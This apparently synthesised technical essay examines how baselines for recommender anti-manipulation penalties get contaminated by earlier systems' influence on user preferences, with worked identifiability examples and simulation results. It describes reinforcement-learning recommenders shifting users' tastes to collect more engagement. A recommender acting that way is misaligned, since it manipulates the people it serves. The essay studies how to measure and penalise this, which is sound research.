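# Natural-drift baselines fitted to users already shaped by past recommender systems

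## What an anti-manipulation penalty compares users with

A recommender system is software that picks the few videos, posts or products a person sees from a stock too large to browse. Social networks, video sites and online shops all use one, and they mostly tune it to raise engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and other measurable signs of attention. People's tastes respond to what they see, so a system that caters to a taste can also change it. To limit that influence, some researchers have proposed training recommenders with a penalty for shifting a user's preferences away from the course they would have followed anyway.

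Suppose a user joined a video site in 2021 to watch woodworking tutorials and had a mild interest in political commentary. By 2026, the user mostly watches commentary and has only a mild interest in woodworking. Some of that change would have happened without the site, because of an election, a new job, or boredom with woodworking. Some of it may be due to the site's recommender, which showed the user commentary for five years because commentary kept people watching. The company now wants to install a new recommender that does not manipulate anyone. Before it can calculate the anti-manipulation penalty, it has to decide how much of the five-year change to treat as natural. The site's records don't separate the two causes, because they contain a single history in which both acted at once.

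### Preferences as a hidden state

A recommender policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show a user, given the user's history. In this work, "preference" refers only to the hidden state that determines how much a user values or engages with each kind of content at a given time. The platform never observes this state, only what it showed and what the user picked.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item of content as a list of the same length, $x$. The item's value to the user is $x \cdot u_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the first number stands for woodworking and the second for commentary, and the user above went from (0.96, 0.28) in 2021 to (0.6, 0.8) in 2026, then the value of a commentary video,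 (0, 1), to this user rose from 0.28 to 0.8. At each step the policy puts together a slate, or list of items. The user picks one, and the user's internal state, including preferences, shifts in response. Carroll and colleagues concede that a quantity built to explain momentary choices does not capture what a person wants over the long run.

Recommender policies were traditionally myopic, aimed at what the user would like right now. Platforms have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error and can reward total engagement over many steps. Such a policy can collect more engagement later if it uses its first steps to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The site may have more content for those preferences, a strong taste may bring more clicks than a lukewarm one, and users with predictable choices are easier to please. This can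 happen without any engineer intending it, because training favours whatever sequence of slates of recommendations scores highest, and the score depends partly on how tastes respond to those slates.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example of this. Bob does not want to see conspiracy content, but exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who does. Suppose we score each step by Bob's preferences at that step, which is roughly what counting clicks does. The first exposure then scores −100 and each later one scores 100. The best-scoring policy leaves Bob alone if there is only one step, but converts him if there are three or more.

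The same paper proves a more general version for users with two possible preference states, in a deterministic environment where only the system's action can trigger the change and nothing can undo it. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average available without it by some margin, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward once to make the change but collects the gain at every step from then on.

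Shortening the planning horizon does not solve the problem. Clickbait is the best choice for a policy optimized one step ahead, and the resulting loss of users' trust lowers the score only of a policy optimized over a longer horizon. This is why researchers are interested in changing what the system optimizes.

### From logs to a penalty

The 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues uses a platform's logs of slates and picks to train a preference dynamics model, which predicts how preferences change with the content shown. The logs don't record preferences, so these have to be inferred from the picks. A network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. A separate choice model converts that distribution into a probability for each item on the next slate, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit users' actual picks.

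They assume that the choice model is known. In this model, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to how common the item is on the slate and grows exponentially with the item's value to that user. They defend this strong assumption by arguing that inferring a hidden state from picks alone seems too hard without it or some other assumption. Earlier work on preference shifts made the stronger assumption that the full law by which preferences change is known.

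A trained model can be used to estimate how a user's preferences would develop under a policy that no one has deployed. The procedure takes the user's history, draws a slate from the new policy and a simulated choice from it, adds both to the history, and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives the expected course of the user's preferences. These estimates depend on the model making sensible predictions for histories unlike those it was trained on. In the 2022 paper, the hope that this will work with real data depends on having logs collected under many diverse policies.

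What remains is to decide which courses are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do not try to say which changes of taste are good. They name a few courses that they are willing to trust, call them "safe shifts", and treat a large departure from them as suspect. The measure of departure is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi} \;-\; x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being evaluated, and $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks at time $t$ from the slate $\pi$ offers. $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences at that time under $\pi$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences the same user would have had on the safe course. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in slates, picks and preference changes, and the sum runs over all time steps. The expected sum measures how much less the user would have valued the items they chose under $\pi$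 if they had been on the safe course.

Suppose a new policy keeps the example user at (0.6, 0.8) and serves commentary. If the safe course holds this user at their 2021 tastes, each commentary video adds 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52 to the distance. If the safe course starts at their 2026 tastes and stays there, each of the same videos adds 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

$D$ is only loosely a distance. It reflects a change in taste only through the items the user picks, so a policy under which someone loses all interest in woodworking may incur no penalty for it if that person only ever picks commentary and likes it as much as on the safe course. $D$ can also be negative, when the user would have liked the picked items more on the safe course than under the policy. The 2022 paper notes that other measures could replace it.

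### Two baselines in one objective

The course of preferences against which one measures a policy's effect is the baseline, and a drift penalty is a term in the training objective that lowers a policy's score as the preferences it induces depart from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines at once. One is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, held constant. The other, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, is the course that preferences would take under a recommender that fills its slates at random. Subtracting both distances from total engagement gives

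$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi}\right] \;-\; \nu_1\, D(u^{\pi},u_0) \;-\; \nu_2\, D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{rnd}}),$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. Both distances contain the engagement term $x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi}$, so one can collect the terms, and as long as $\nu_1+\nu_2$ is below 1 the objective is equivalent to

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\pi} \;+\; \nu_1'\; x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2'\; x_t^{\pi}\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\,\right],$$

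with each new weight equal to the old one divided by $1-\nu_1-\nu_2$. The second form is easier to read. It scores every pick by the tastes the user has now, by those the user began with, and by those the user would have developed under random slates. A policy does well when its recommendations suit all of them. In their simulations Carroll and colleagues weight the terms equally, which corresponds to $\nu_1=\nu_2=1/3$ in the first form.

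Each baseline has an obvious defect, so using both is a hedge. Under the initial-preferences baseline, every change counts as a departure, including changes that any adult goes through in five years, and a system that only minimized this distance would keep people's preferences fixed. The random recommender is meant to allow for such changes by approximating natural drift, which is how preferences would have changed without the recommender's influence, however one defines that absence.

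The definition of natural drift that Carroll and colleagues would have liked to use involves a user who can survey all available content and has full control over how their own tastes develop. No one has data on such a person. Random exposure, in which content is chosen by chance rather than by predicted interest, at least takes the choice of slates away from the policy. But a user who sees only random slates has a very different experience from a person with no recommender at all. In most applications, moreover, no user will have used a random recommender for long, if at all. The dynamics model therefore also has to simulate how preferences would change under random exposure, although it was trained on data from users of other systems.

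In the later paper, from 2024, Carroll and colleagues make the comparison explicit. They argue that anyone who says a system influenced someone has to answer the question "relative to what?" They compare with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. Under their definition, a policy influences the user if the probabilities of the different paths the user's preferences may take differ from those under inaction. They acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard to define. On a video site, for example, inaction could mean showing a blank screen, an alphabetical list or a random slate.

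### Removing the incentive instead

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, with users' preferences as a leading example. They propose a system that gains nothing by changing preferences, whether or not preferences then change, rather than a penalty on change.

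The method uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A recommendation can affect later engagement by several routes. It may bring the user back because the service was good, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as fair, or it may change what the user likes. They include the first route and exclude the second when they score an action. The score is the return the action would have brought if preferences had followed what they call their "natural" distribution, the course preferences would have taken under some default action.

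The natural distribution is never directly visible, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate it:

- Choose a trusted policy and simulate how preferences would evolve under it. They consider this the most principled option, and it requires a simulation of users good enough to carry the exercise.
- Assume a rule of drift. In their own recommender simulation, for example, the topic a user likes best becomes slightly more liked at every step. The designers must already know how preferences tend to move.
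- Fix preferences at a recorded value, such as the initial one, which is reasonable if one expects them to change little.

The fixed state corresponds to $u_0$ in the penalty of Carroll and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues also try a trusted policy that recommends at random, which corresponds to $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues group both 2022 proposals as methods that evaluate each step by the preferences a person would have had without the system.

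Carroll's penalty and the path-specific objective differ in how they treat the first term of the penalized objective, engagement under the preferences that the policy itself has induced. Carroll's penalty leaves that term in place, so the policy can still gain engagement by shifting users' tastes, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. The path-specific objective removes the gain but does not penalize accidental shifts in taste. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only where side effects on preferences are unlikely to be harmful, a condition they call stability and do not know how to prove.

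A faulty baseline therefore does different damage in the two methods. Cutting the causal route removes the incentive to shift preferences under any default that does not depend on the action being evaluated, even a bad one. However, the system will still serve the tastes that the baseline supplies. In one of their toy examples, an agent refuses to push a person off a narrow path to get past, but takes the path once the person has fallen into the river for some other reason. Similarly, a recommender built this way would not push the woodworker further towards commentary, but if a predecessor had already done so, it would treat commentary as the taste to cater to.

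The baseline of a drift penalty determines the size and even the direction of the correction. Suppose the new policy returns the user to their 2021 tastes, (0.96, 0.28), by showing woodworking videos, (1, 0). If the baseline is fixed at the user's 2026 tastes, each of those videos adds 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36 to the distance. The system would then be penalized for reversing its predecessor's effect on the user, but not for preserving it.

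More recent proposals also need a baseline. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) limit how far a system may move a person's expected preferences, in total and at any one step, from what they would be under a reference policy. They suggest minimal intervention as the reference in some settings and a human tutor in education, but list the choice of reference as an open question. They also doubt that a no-intervention baseline is enough where a person's preferences already encode harm.

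### Users whom earlier systems have shaped

In practice, the data for any of these baselines come mostly from people who have used recommenders for years. The 2022 paper acknowledges in an appendix that users "have already been biased by the previous policies". Their tastes may already have become extreme, so a forecast from the present will miss some of the harm. Carroll and colleagues respond with a method for reconstructing a user's initial preferences, but it relies on the same logs. The estimates of Farquhar and colleagues, as written, take the user's preferences at the moment of decision as given and project how they would develop from there. Neither method accounts for how those preferences formed.

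The effects of an intervention can also outlast it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended. A dynamics model fitted only to the later records would pick up the new habits without any information about what caused them. Five years of ordinary optimization for engagement is a much longer intervention, and there is usually no group of users who weren't exposed to it.

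A baseline is contaminated if it treats effects of earlier recommender systems as natural. The contamination can enter in any or all of three places.

**Starting-state error** is contamination that occurs when the baseline starts from preferences the old system had already changed. For example, the woodworker's natural course has this error if it starts from the woodworker's tastes in 2026.

**Dynamics error** is contamination because the model treats a tendency produced by the old system's content as the users' own. For example, users might have moved towards commentary because the site kept showing it to them, but the model would count this as natural drift.

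**Surroundings error** is contamination that arises because follow lists, available content or other users are still shaped by the old system. For example, even a random slate draws on a catalogue that creators filled with whatever the old system used to promote.

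## Why logged data can hide past influence

A preference dynamics model can fit a platform's records perfectly and still attribute the old recommender's influence to the users' own tendencies. An example with one preference and one kind of content shows how.

Let $x_t$ be a user's taste for political commentary at step $t$, measured so that 0 is the level it would settle at if content had no effect. Let $s_t$ be how strongly the content shown at that step leans towards commentary, from 0 for a neutral feed to 1 for a feed full of it. At each step, the user's own tendency closes a tenth of the gap between the taste and 0, and the content closes a fifth of the gap between the taste and $s_t$:

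$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,(0 - x_t) + 0.2\,(s_t - x_t) = 0.7\,x_t + 0.2\,s_t.$$

Suppose the platform can observe $x_t$ exactly, which no real platform can, and the old recommender always showed $s = 1$. A new user who starts at 0 moves to 0.2, then 0.34, then 0.438, and settles at two thirds, where the two pulls cancel out.

### Different models with the same fit

An analyst who has only these records could fit a model in which content has no effect at all:

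$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3\,(0.667 - x_t) = 0.7\,x_t + 0.2.$$

In this no-effect model, users naturally drift toward 0.667, closing 30% of the remaining gap at each step. When $s = 1$, the true formula also reduces to $0.7x_t + 0.2$, so the two models agree at every step, whatever a user's starting taste.

Many other models fit equally well. If content closes a fraction $c$ of its gap, the analyst can always choose a natural pull and a natural level that reproduce the records:

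| Content's share of the pull, $c$ | Natural pull | Natural level | Where users would settle if shown $s = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no-effect model) | 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 (true model) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.167 |

The last row exaggerates the old system's influence, so the mistake can go in either direction.

Testing the models on held-out users does not help, because the old recommender showed those users $s = 1$ too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a model predicts behaviour well, this can give confidence in using it to evaluate and penalize preference shifts. In this example, all four models predict behaviour under the old system without error but give completely different predictions of what would happen without it.

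Real logs are harder to work with because they record only picks. Carroll and colleagues note that different beliefs about a user's preferences may imply exactly the same pattern of picks. This did not cause trouble in their simulations, which they attribute to the form they chose for the model's output.

### What happens to the penalty

A simplified example shows how the wrong model affects a drift penalty. The penalty is the distance between where users settle under a policy and where they settle under the baseline, a neutral recommender that always shows $s = 0$. Under this baseline, users actually settle at 0, but the no-effect model predicts 0.667.

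Suppose one new policy continues to show $s = 1$ and holds users at 0.667, while a second shows $s = 0$ and lets them return to 0. Measured against the true baseline, the first policy incurs a penalty of 0.667 and the second incurs none. Measured against the no-effect model's baseline, the penalties are reversed, so the policy that undoes the old manipulation is penalized and the one that preserves it is not. With the model in the table's second row, whose baseline settles at 0.333, both policies incur a penalty of 0.333.

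These figures assume that the company measures users' tastes after deploying each policy. If it instead trains the policy on simulated users, as Carroll and colleagues do, the no-effect model also generates those users. Simulated users then stay at 0.667 under either policy, so neither policy is penalized and their scores differ only in engagement. The reversal appears later, when the company compares real users with the baseline.

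### Errors that remain with the right dynamics

Even if the analyst has the true formula, the baseline is wrong if it starts from today's tastes. Starting at 0.667, under neutral content, the baseline moves to 0.467, 0.327 and 0.229 over three steps. A user who had never met the old system would have stayed at 0. A policy that holds users at 0.667 accumulates a distance of 0.98 from the baseline over the three steps, but the correct total, measured from 0, is 2.

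This starting-state error fades as the baseline approaches 0, and only 0.019 is left after ten steps. How fast it fades depends on what replaces the recommender in the baseline. If users saw no content of this kind, only their own tendency would move the baseline, which would still be at 0.486 after three steps.

Running the formula backwards to estimate users' original tastes magnifies measurement error. With $s = 1$, the previous taste is $(x_{t+1} - 0.2)/0.7$. The no-effect model gives the same answer, so this reconstruction does not require knowing how much of the change content caused. But each step back divides any measurement error by 0.7, so after ten steps, an error of 0.01 in today's taste becomes an error of about 0.35 in the estimate of the original taste.

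Carroll and colleagues propose a two-stage method. One network estimates a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and another projects how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. If the first stage works, its estimate is free of past influence and can be used for a baseline that holds initial preferences constant. A baseline that allows for natural drift also needs the second stage, which reintroduces the dynamics error. Even when the first stage correctly recovers an initial preference of 0, the no-effect model predicts that the user will return to 0.667 under a neutral feed.

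Surroundings error can distort a baseline even when both the dynamics and the starting point are right. For example, a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order, is often used as a stand-in for having no recommender. If half of its posts come from accounts that the user followed because the old system promoted them, and those posts have $s = 1$ while the rest have $s = 0$, the feed's average is $s = 0.5$. Users then settle at 0.333 on average, even if they start at 0. Unlike the starting-state error in this example, this error lasts as long as the follow list does.

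### When the effect of content can be estimated

An analyst cannot rule out the no-effect model because the records lack overlap. Overlap exists when a system has shown similar users content that differs enough for an analyst to estimate its effect. Without overlap or further assumptions about the form of the effect, no amount of the same kind of data will let an analyst separate the content's effect from what users would have done anyway.

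In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove a general version of this result. They study predictions that change the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They ask what outcome a person with given features would have if the prediction were set to a chosen value. The prediction's effect on the outcome is identifiable if only one answer is compatible with the assumptions and with unlimited data of the kind collected. In the commentary example, the user's current taste corresponds to the features, the content shown to the prediction, and the user's next taste to the outcome.

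Their central negative result is that the size of a prediction's effect on the outcome is not identifiable when the system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same features. The records then contain only one prediction for each set of features, so a model that ignores the prediction and uses only the features can fit them just as well.

Logged data can have this problem even when feeds vary a great deal. Suppose the old recommender personalized its content by the rule $s = 0.5 + 0.5x$. Users with different tastes then saw different content, and each user's feed changed over time. Substituting the rule into the true formula gives $x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + 0.1$. The same equation would hold if content had no effect and users naturally drifted toward 0.5, closing 20% of the gap at each step. The data can't distinguish these two explanations because users with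 the same taste all saw the same content.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested how this affects an ordinary regression by simulating outcomes for people described in US census data. They fitted a linear model to 200,000 examples, which included the prediction each person had received from a deterministic linear predictor. The fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part that came from the person's own features. It failed badly when they changed the predictor, even where the true effect of predictions was weak. Leaving the predictions out of the regression gave smaller errors.

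Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem either, because the error grows with the strength of the effect and with the distance between the old and new predictions. In the commentary example, a model that ignores content and learns from $s = 1$ is wrong by 0.2 at the first step under $s = 0$.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered, provided the platform recorded its predictions.

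The most dependable way to detect past influence is to use randomness in the old system. Suppose the system had shown neutral content to a randomly chosen tenth of the users whose taste was at 0.667. Their taste would have fallen to 0.467 while the others' stayed at 0.667, and the difference of 0.2 is the effect of the content. In the census simulations, even a little noise in the predictions was enough to estimate the effect, though with 200,000 examples. Noise confined to a small range only supports conclusions about systems close to the old one.

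A second possibility is that the old system followed a more complicated rule than people's own tendencies do. If the recommender had set $s = x^2$, the next taste would be $0.7x + 0.2x^2$. An analyst who knew that natural drift is linear in $x$ could attribute the $0.2x^2$ term to content. This requires no randomness, but the analyst needs a reason to believe that natural drift is linear. Such a reason is hard to find for political tastes over five years.

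The third possibility arises when the system makes discrete choices. Suppose it showed $s = 1$ to users above 0.5 and $s = 0$ to the rest. A user at 0.49 would move to 0.343 and a user at 0.51 to 0.557. Their tastes were almost identical beforehand, so nearly all of the resulting difference must come from the content. Applying this estimate to users far from the threshold requires assuming that content has the same effect at every level of taste.

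Some other assumptions behind these results fit recommenders badly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues take the features as fixed, but a user's current taste is partly the result of earlier recommendations. They also assume that a prediction about one person does not affect anyone else, although people share posts and influence one another. They say both complications need further work. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) also treats identifiability as an important practical obstacle to learning such effects from observational data. It mentions attempts to estimate these effects, including one that applies control theory to users' repeated interactions with a platform.

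### Effects that an experiment cannot isolate

Random assignment can establish how one recommendation changes a user's tastes at the next step, but some anti-manipulation objectives require more. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on path-specific effects, which experiments cannot identify beyond a single step.

A difficulty arises when a variable lies on both a route the objective counts and a route it excludes. In one recommender simulation, the objective counts effects through loyalty to the site and excludes effects through preferences. A recommendation that makes a user more loyal leads to more visits and so more engagement, which should count, but the extra visits also expose the user to more content that may change their tastes, and the objective should exclude that effect. The score therefore combines the loyalty that follows the actual recommendation with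 the tastes that would have followed from the user's loyalty under a default recommendation, but nobody can observe the same user in both situations.

Suppose engagement equals visits times taste, and an experiment randomly divides users with identical histories into two groups. In the group given the recommendation, half visit three times and half visit once. In the group given the default, half visit often and develop a taste of 1, while half visit rarely and keep a taste of 0. Calculating the score requires combining visits from the first group with tastes from the second, as though they belonged to the same people.

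If the same people would visit often in both situations, the average is $(3\times1 + 1\times0)/2 = 1.5$. If the recommendation attracts exactly the people who would otherwise have stayed away, the average is $(1\times1 + 3\times0)/2 = 0.5$. Both possibilities produce the same experimental results, however many people take part.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, one can identify the effect by adding an assumption about how the two situations are related, such as that they are independent. Assuming independence would give an average of 1 here. Such an assumption is reasonable in a simulation that the designer controls. With real users, milder assumptions may sometimes yield only a range.

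The penalty proposed by Carroll and colleagues also combines two situations. It values the items a user picks under the new policy by the tastes the same user would have had on the safe course. Their method links the two situations by estimating the user's initial preferences. They concede that this loses accuracy because it does not recover the rest of the user's internal state, such as what the user expects from future feeds.

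### Preferences that move in different directions

In the commentary example, the same content pulls everyone towards the same point. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a richer model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A user's preferences $p_t$ and an item $q_t$ are both lists of numbers, scaled to length 1. After the user consumes the item, the preferences become

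$$p_{t+1} \;\propto\; p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t\cdot q_t)\,q_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ sets how strongly the user responds and the symbol $\propto$ means that one rescales the result to length 1. If the user likes the item, $p_t \cdot q_t$ is positive and the preferences turn towards it. If the user dislikes it, the product is negative and they turn away.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a system keeps recommending the same item forever, the preferences of a user who likes it at all converge to the item's direction, and those of a user who dislikes it converge to the opposite direction. If $\eta$ is constant, each step divides the tangent of the angle between the preferences and the direction they converge to by $1+\eta$.

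The woodworker described earlier had tastes of (0.96, 0.28) in 2021, where 0.28 represents a mild interest in commentary. If $\eta = 0.2$, eight commentary videos, each represented by (0, 1), move these tastes to about (0.62, 0.78), close to the 2026 tastes of (0.6, 0.8). The same videos would move someone who began with an equally mild dislike, (0.96, −0.28), to about (0.62, −0.78).

This makes an old system's influence easier to miss. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, the average interest in commentary stays at zero while the population splits into two camps, so an analyst who looks only at averages would conclude that the videos had no effect. Following individuals would reveal the split, but the analyst could still attribute it to human nature, because a model in which mild opinions harden by themselves fits the data equally well if the system always showed the same item.

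Dean and Morgenstern also show that an analyst can recover users' initial preferences from their reactions, at least within some neighbourhood of the true answer, if the recommended items point in enough different directions to span the whole space of preferences. Eight commentary videos in a row don't meet that condition. The result also assumes that reactions contain no noise and that the analyst already knows how preferences respond to content.

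Dean and Morgenstern's model has no natural drift, because preferences stay fixed between recommendations. They leave to future work the questions of how preferences might change through internal processes and how to estimate such changes from data, both of which a natural-drift baseline needs to answer.

### Logs from many policies

Carroll and colleagues are hopeful about real data because platforms change their recommenders often, so their logs rarely come from a single policy. Diverse policies can provide overlap, but whether they do depends on how the policies differ and which users saw each one.

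Carroll and colleagues deliberately made the logs in their simulation diverse. Half of the 10,000 recorded histories came from a policy that chose at random among slates centred on different parts of the full content range. The other half came from a policy that showed a uniform mix of all content 80% of the time and a randomly chosen slate from the same set otherwise. The uniform mix was also the slate used to define natural drift. They wanted to represent a setting in which the logs contain policies similar to the safe one. The simulation does not show whether the method would work with logs from systems that pursued engagement.

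Suppose a site tried many recommenders over five years, all tuned for engagement, and each showed commentary with a strength between 0.9 and 1. If the site assigned them to users at random, the logs contain information about the effect of content. Users who always saw $s = 0.9$ settle at 0.6, and users who always saw $s = 1$ settle at 0.667. An analyst who assumes the effect is linear can extrapolate to $s = 0$ and correctly conclude that users would settle at 0.

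With noisy measurements, however, a site that splits its users between 0.9 and 1 needs about a hundred times as much data to make this estimate as precisely as one that splits them between 0 and 1. Even with enough data, the site can't check whether the straight line continues below 0.9. Suppose people who see only weaker commentary find stronger material by themselves, so that anything below 0.9 affects them like 0.9. A model based on this assumption fits all the logs exactly and predicts that users would settle at 0.6 under a neutral feed. Using it as a baseline would mean treating nearly all of the old system's influence as natural.

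Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend that designers make small updates to a predictor and explore gradually. In their simulations with 5,000 examples, both the error and its variability grew as the new predictor moved away from the old one. A platform can follow this advice when it introduces a new policy, but not as easily when it calculates a baseline, because the absence of a recommender is likely to be far from anything an engagement-driven system did.

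Which users saw which policy also matters. If the site used one recommender until 2023 and another afterwards, any difference between them coincides with everything else that changed in those years. If several recommenders all learned from the same clicks, they may well choose nearly the same videos for any given user, however different their designs. Even ideal diversity of policies helps only with dynamics error, not with starting-state error or surroundings error.

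### Checking a log for overlap

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define a new system as having "output overlap" with an old one if, for every kind of person, the old system had some chance of producing any output that the new one might produce. An analyst using a drift penalty has to check this for both the new policy and the baseline policy, because the penalty compares how preferences would develop under each. To check the baseline, the analyst can group users with similar histories and measure how often the old system showed each group the content that a neutral or random recommender would show. If it never did, the baseline for that group comes from the model's assumptions.

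Detecting past influence in logged data requires a record of what each user saw, including the items they did not pick, and ideally the probability that the system would show each set of items. Without those probabilities, the analyst has to estimate them from the user's history. Two users with identical records may also have different tastes.

The test has to cover whole sequences, because preferences develop over many steps. Suppose the old system randomly showed a neutral slate 5% of the time. Out of a million users, about 50,000 would see one at any given step, but only about 125 would see three in a row, and practically nobody would see ten in a row. The log would contain good evidence about the immediate effect of neutral content but almost none about its effect over a year. Estimating the longer effect would require a model that links one step to the next.

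Another check is to predict the content shown from everything the system knew about the user. Only the variation this prediction leaves unexplained can help separate the effect of content from users' own tendencies. Under the rule $s = 0.5 + 0.5x$, there is none. If some variation remains, the analyst has to find out what caused it. The best source is a deliberate test in which the platform showed some users randomly chosen content. An editor's decision to promote election coverage is much less useful, because the election may have changed tastes directly.

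To measure how far the baseline depends on assumptions, an analyst can also fix the effect of content at a series of values, fit the rest of the model each time, and compare the fit and the resulting baseline, as in the table above. Given the form of the model, the data constrain the baseline if the fit gets clearly worse away from one value, but not if the fit barely changes while the baseline moves from 0 to 0.667. The analysis is worth repeating with other forms of model, such as one in which weak content has no additional effect, because the apparent constraint may come from assuming a straight line rather than from the data.

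Finally, the analyst can test the whole procedure on simulated users whose response to slates is known. The analyst shows them the slates that the old system really showed and checks whether the procedure recovers that response. If the old system personalized its slates, the simulation also has to reproduce the system's rule for choosing them, because each simulated user's tastes will diverge from the real user's. If the old system had always shown $s = 1$, the procedure would return the same estimate for simulated users who follow the no-effect model as for those who follow the true model.

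## What simulations with known preferences show

In a simulation, researchers decide what users want and how their tastes change, so they can compare an estimated baseline with the true one. Carroll and colleagues tested their drift penalty only on simulated users because they had to let new recommenders interact with users, which a fixed set of records does not allow. They also had to score those recommenders by users' true preferences, which real interactions never reveal. They did not use the true preferences to train the preference dynamics model.

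### Preferences on a circle

Carroll and colleagues represent each preference and each item of content as a point on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. They divide the circle into 36 bins of 10 degrees each. A slate is a distribution over these bins, giving each bin's share of the feed. The available content is spread evenly around the circle.

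How consistently users pick the item they value most depends on where their preferences lie. The parameter β sets this consistency and has local peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Under the paper's choice formula, a user at 80° who sees an even slate picks items worth about 0.45 on average, while a user at 270° picks items worth about 0.86. A recommender can therefore nearly double its engagement by moving users from 80° to 270°, although 270° is no better for them.

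The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences that they expect will make their next pick more valuable. They judge that value nine-tenths by their current preferences and one-tenth by the new ones, so large changes are unlikely. They base their expectations on the current slate, and if one kind of content is twice as common there as another, they expect it to be eight times as common in future. Preferences tend to move toward the regions around 80° and 270°, because users who choose more consistently get more value from their picks.

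All users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. Under even slates, most drift towards 80°, which is the simulation's natural drift. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement drives them to the other region, around 270°. A myopic policy has a similar but weaker effect.

The simulated log contains 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues trained a small transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, on 7,500 of them and tested it on the other 2,500. On the test histories, the network predicted users' next preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule of preference change. It still did well with a moderately wrong choice model, though larger errors made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less accurately, which a real platform could observe.

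### True and estimated scores

Carroll and colleagues first trained policies on the true simulated users and scored them with exact calculations. They then scored the same policies with the learned model, as a real company would have to. The table gives both sets of scores for the two policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each score is a total over a user's history, averaged over 1,000 histories. The last row is the distance from natural drift, which is the first row minus the third.

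| Measure | Without penalty, true | Without penalty, estimated | With penalty, true | With penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Value under initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Value under natural-drift preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Distance from natural drift | 8.58 | 3.53 | 0.71 | 1.54 |

By the true scores, the penalty worked as intended in this setting. Without it, users chose items that, on balance, they would have slightly disliked if their preferences had drifted naturally. This fits the geometry, since an item at 270° is worth cos 190°, or about −0.98, to someone at 80°. With the penalty, the chosen items were worth 4.57 under natural-drift preferences. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. They also judge policies by the sum of the first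 three rows, which is what they trained the penalized policy to maximize. Its higher sum, 16.05 against 6.33, shows that the training succeeded, but is weaker evidence that the sum measures what is good for users.

The estimated scores are less reassuring. The learned model estimated the value of the unpenalized policy's items under natural-drift preferences at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. It therefore put the policy's distance from natural drift at only about two-fifths of the true distance. It overestimated the distance for the penalized policy. It still ranked the two policies correctly, but greatly underestimated the difference between them.

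A plausible reason is that the unpenalized policy kept pushing users in one direction, while the log contained mostly even slates and slates centred on randomly chosen points. The model therefore had very few examples from which to learn the effect of a sustained push. If so, a drift penalty is least accurate for policies that push users persistently, which are the most important ones to detect.

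The method did better as a training tool. Carroll and colleagues trained a penalized policy entirely on picks simulated by the learned model, then tested it on the true users. It scored 5.48 for engagement and 4.43 under natural-drift preferences, close to the scores of the policy trained on the true users. An unpenalized policy trained on the learned model scored −1.83 under natural-drift preferences, though the learned model's estimate was 1.48.

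### The data did not come from an engagement-driven system

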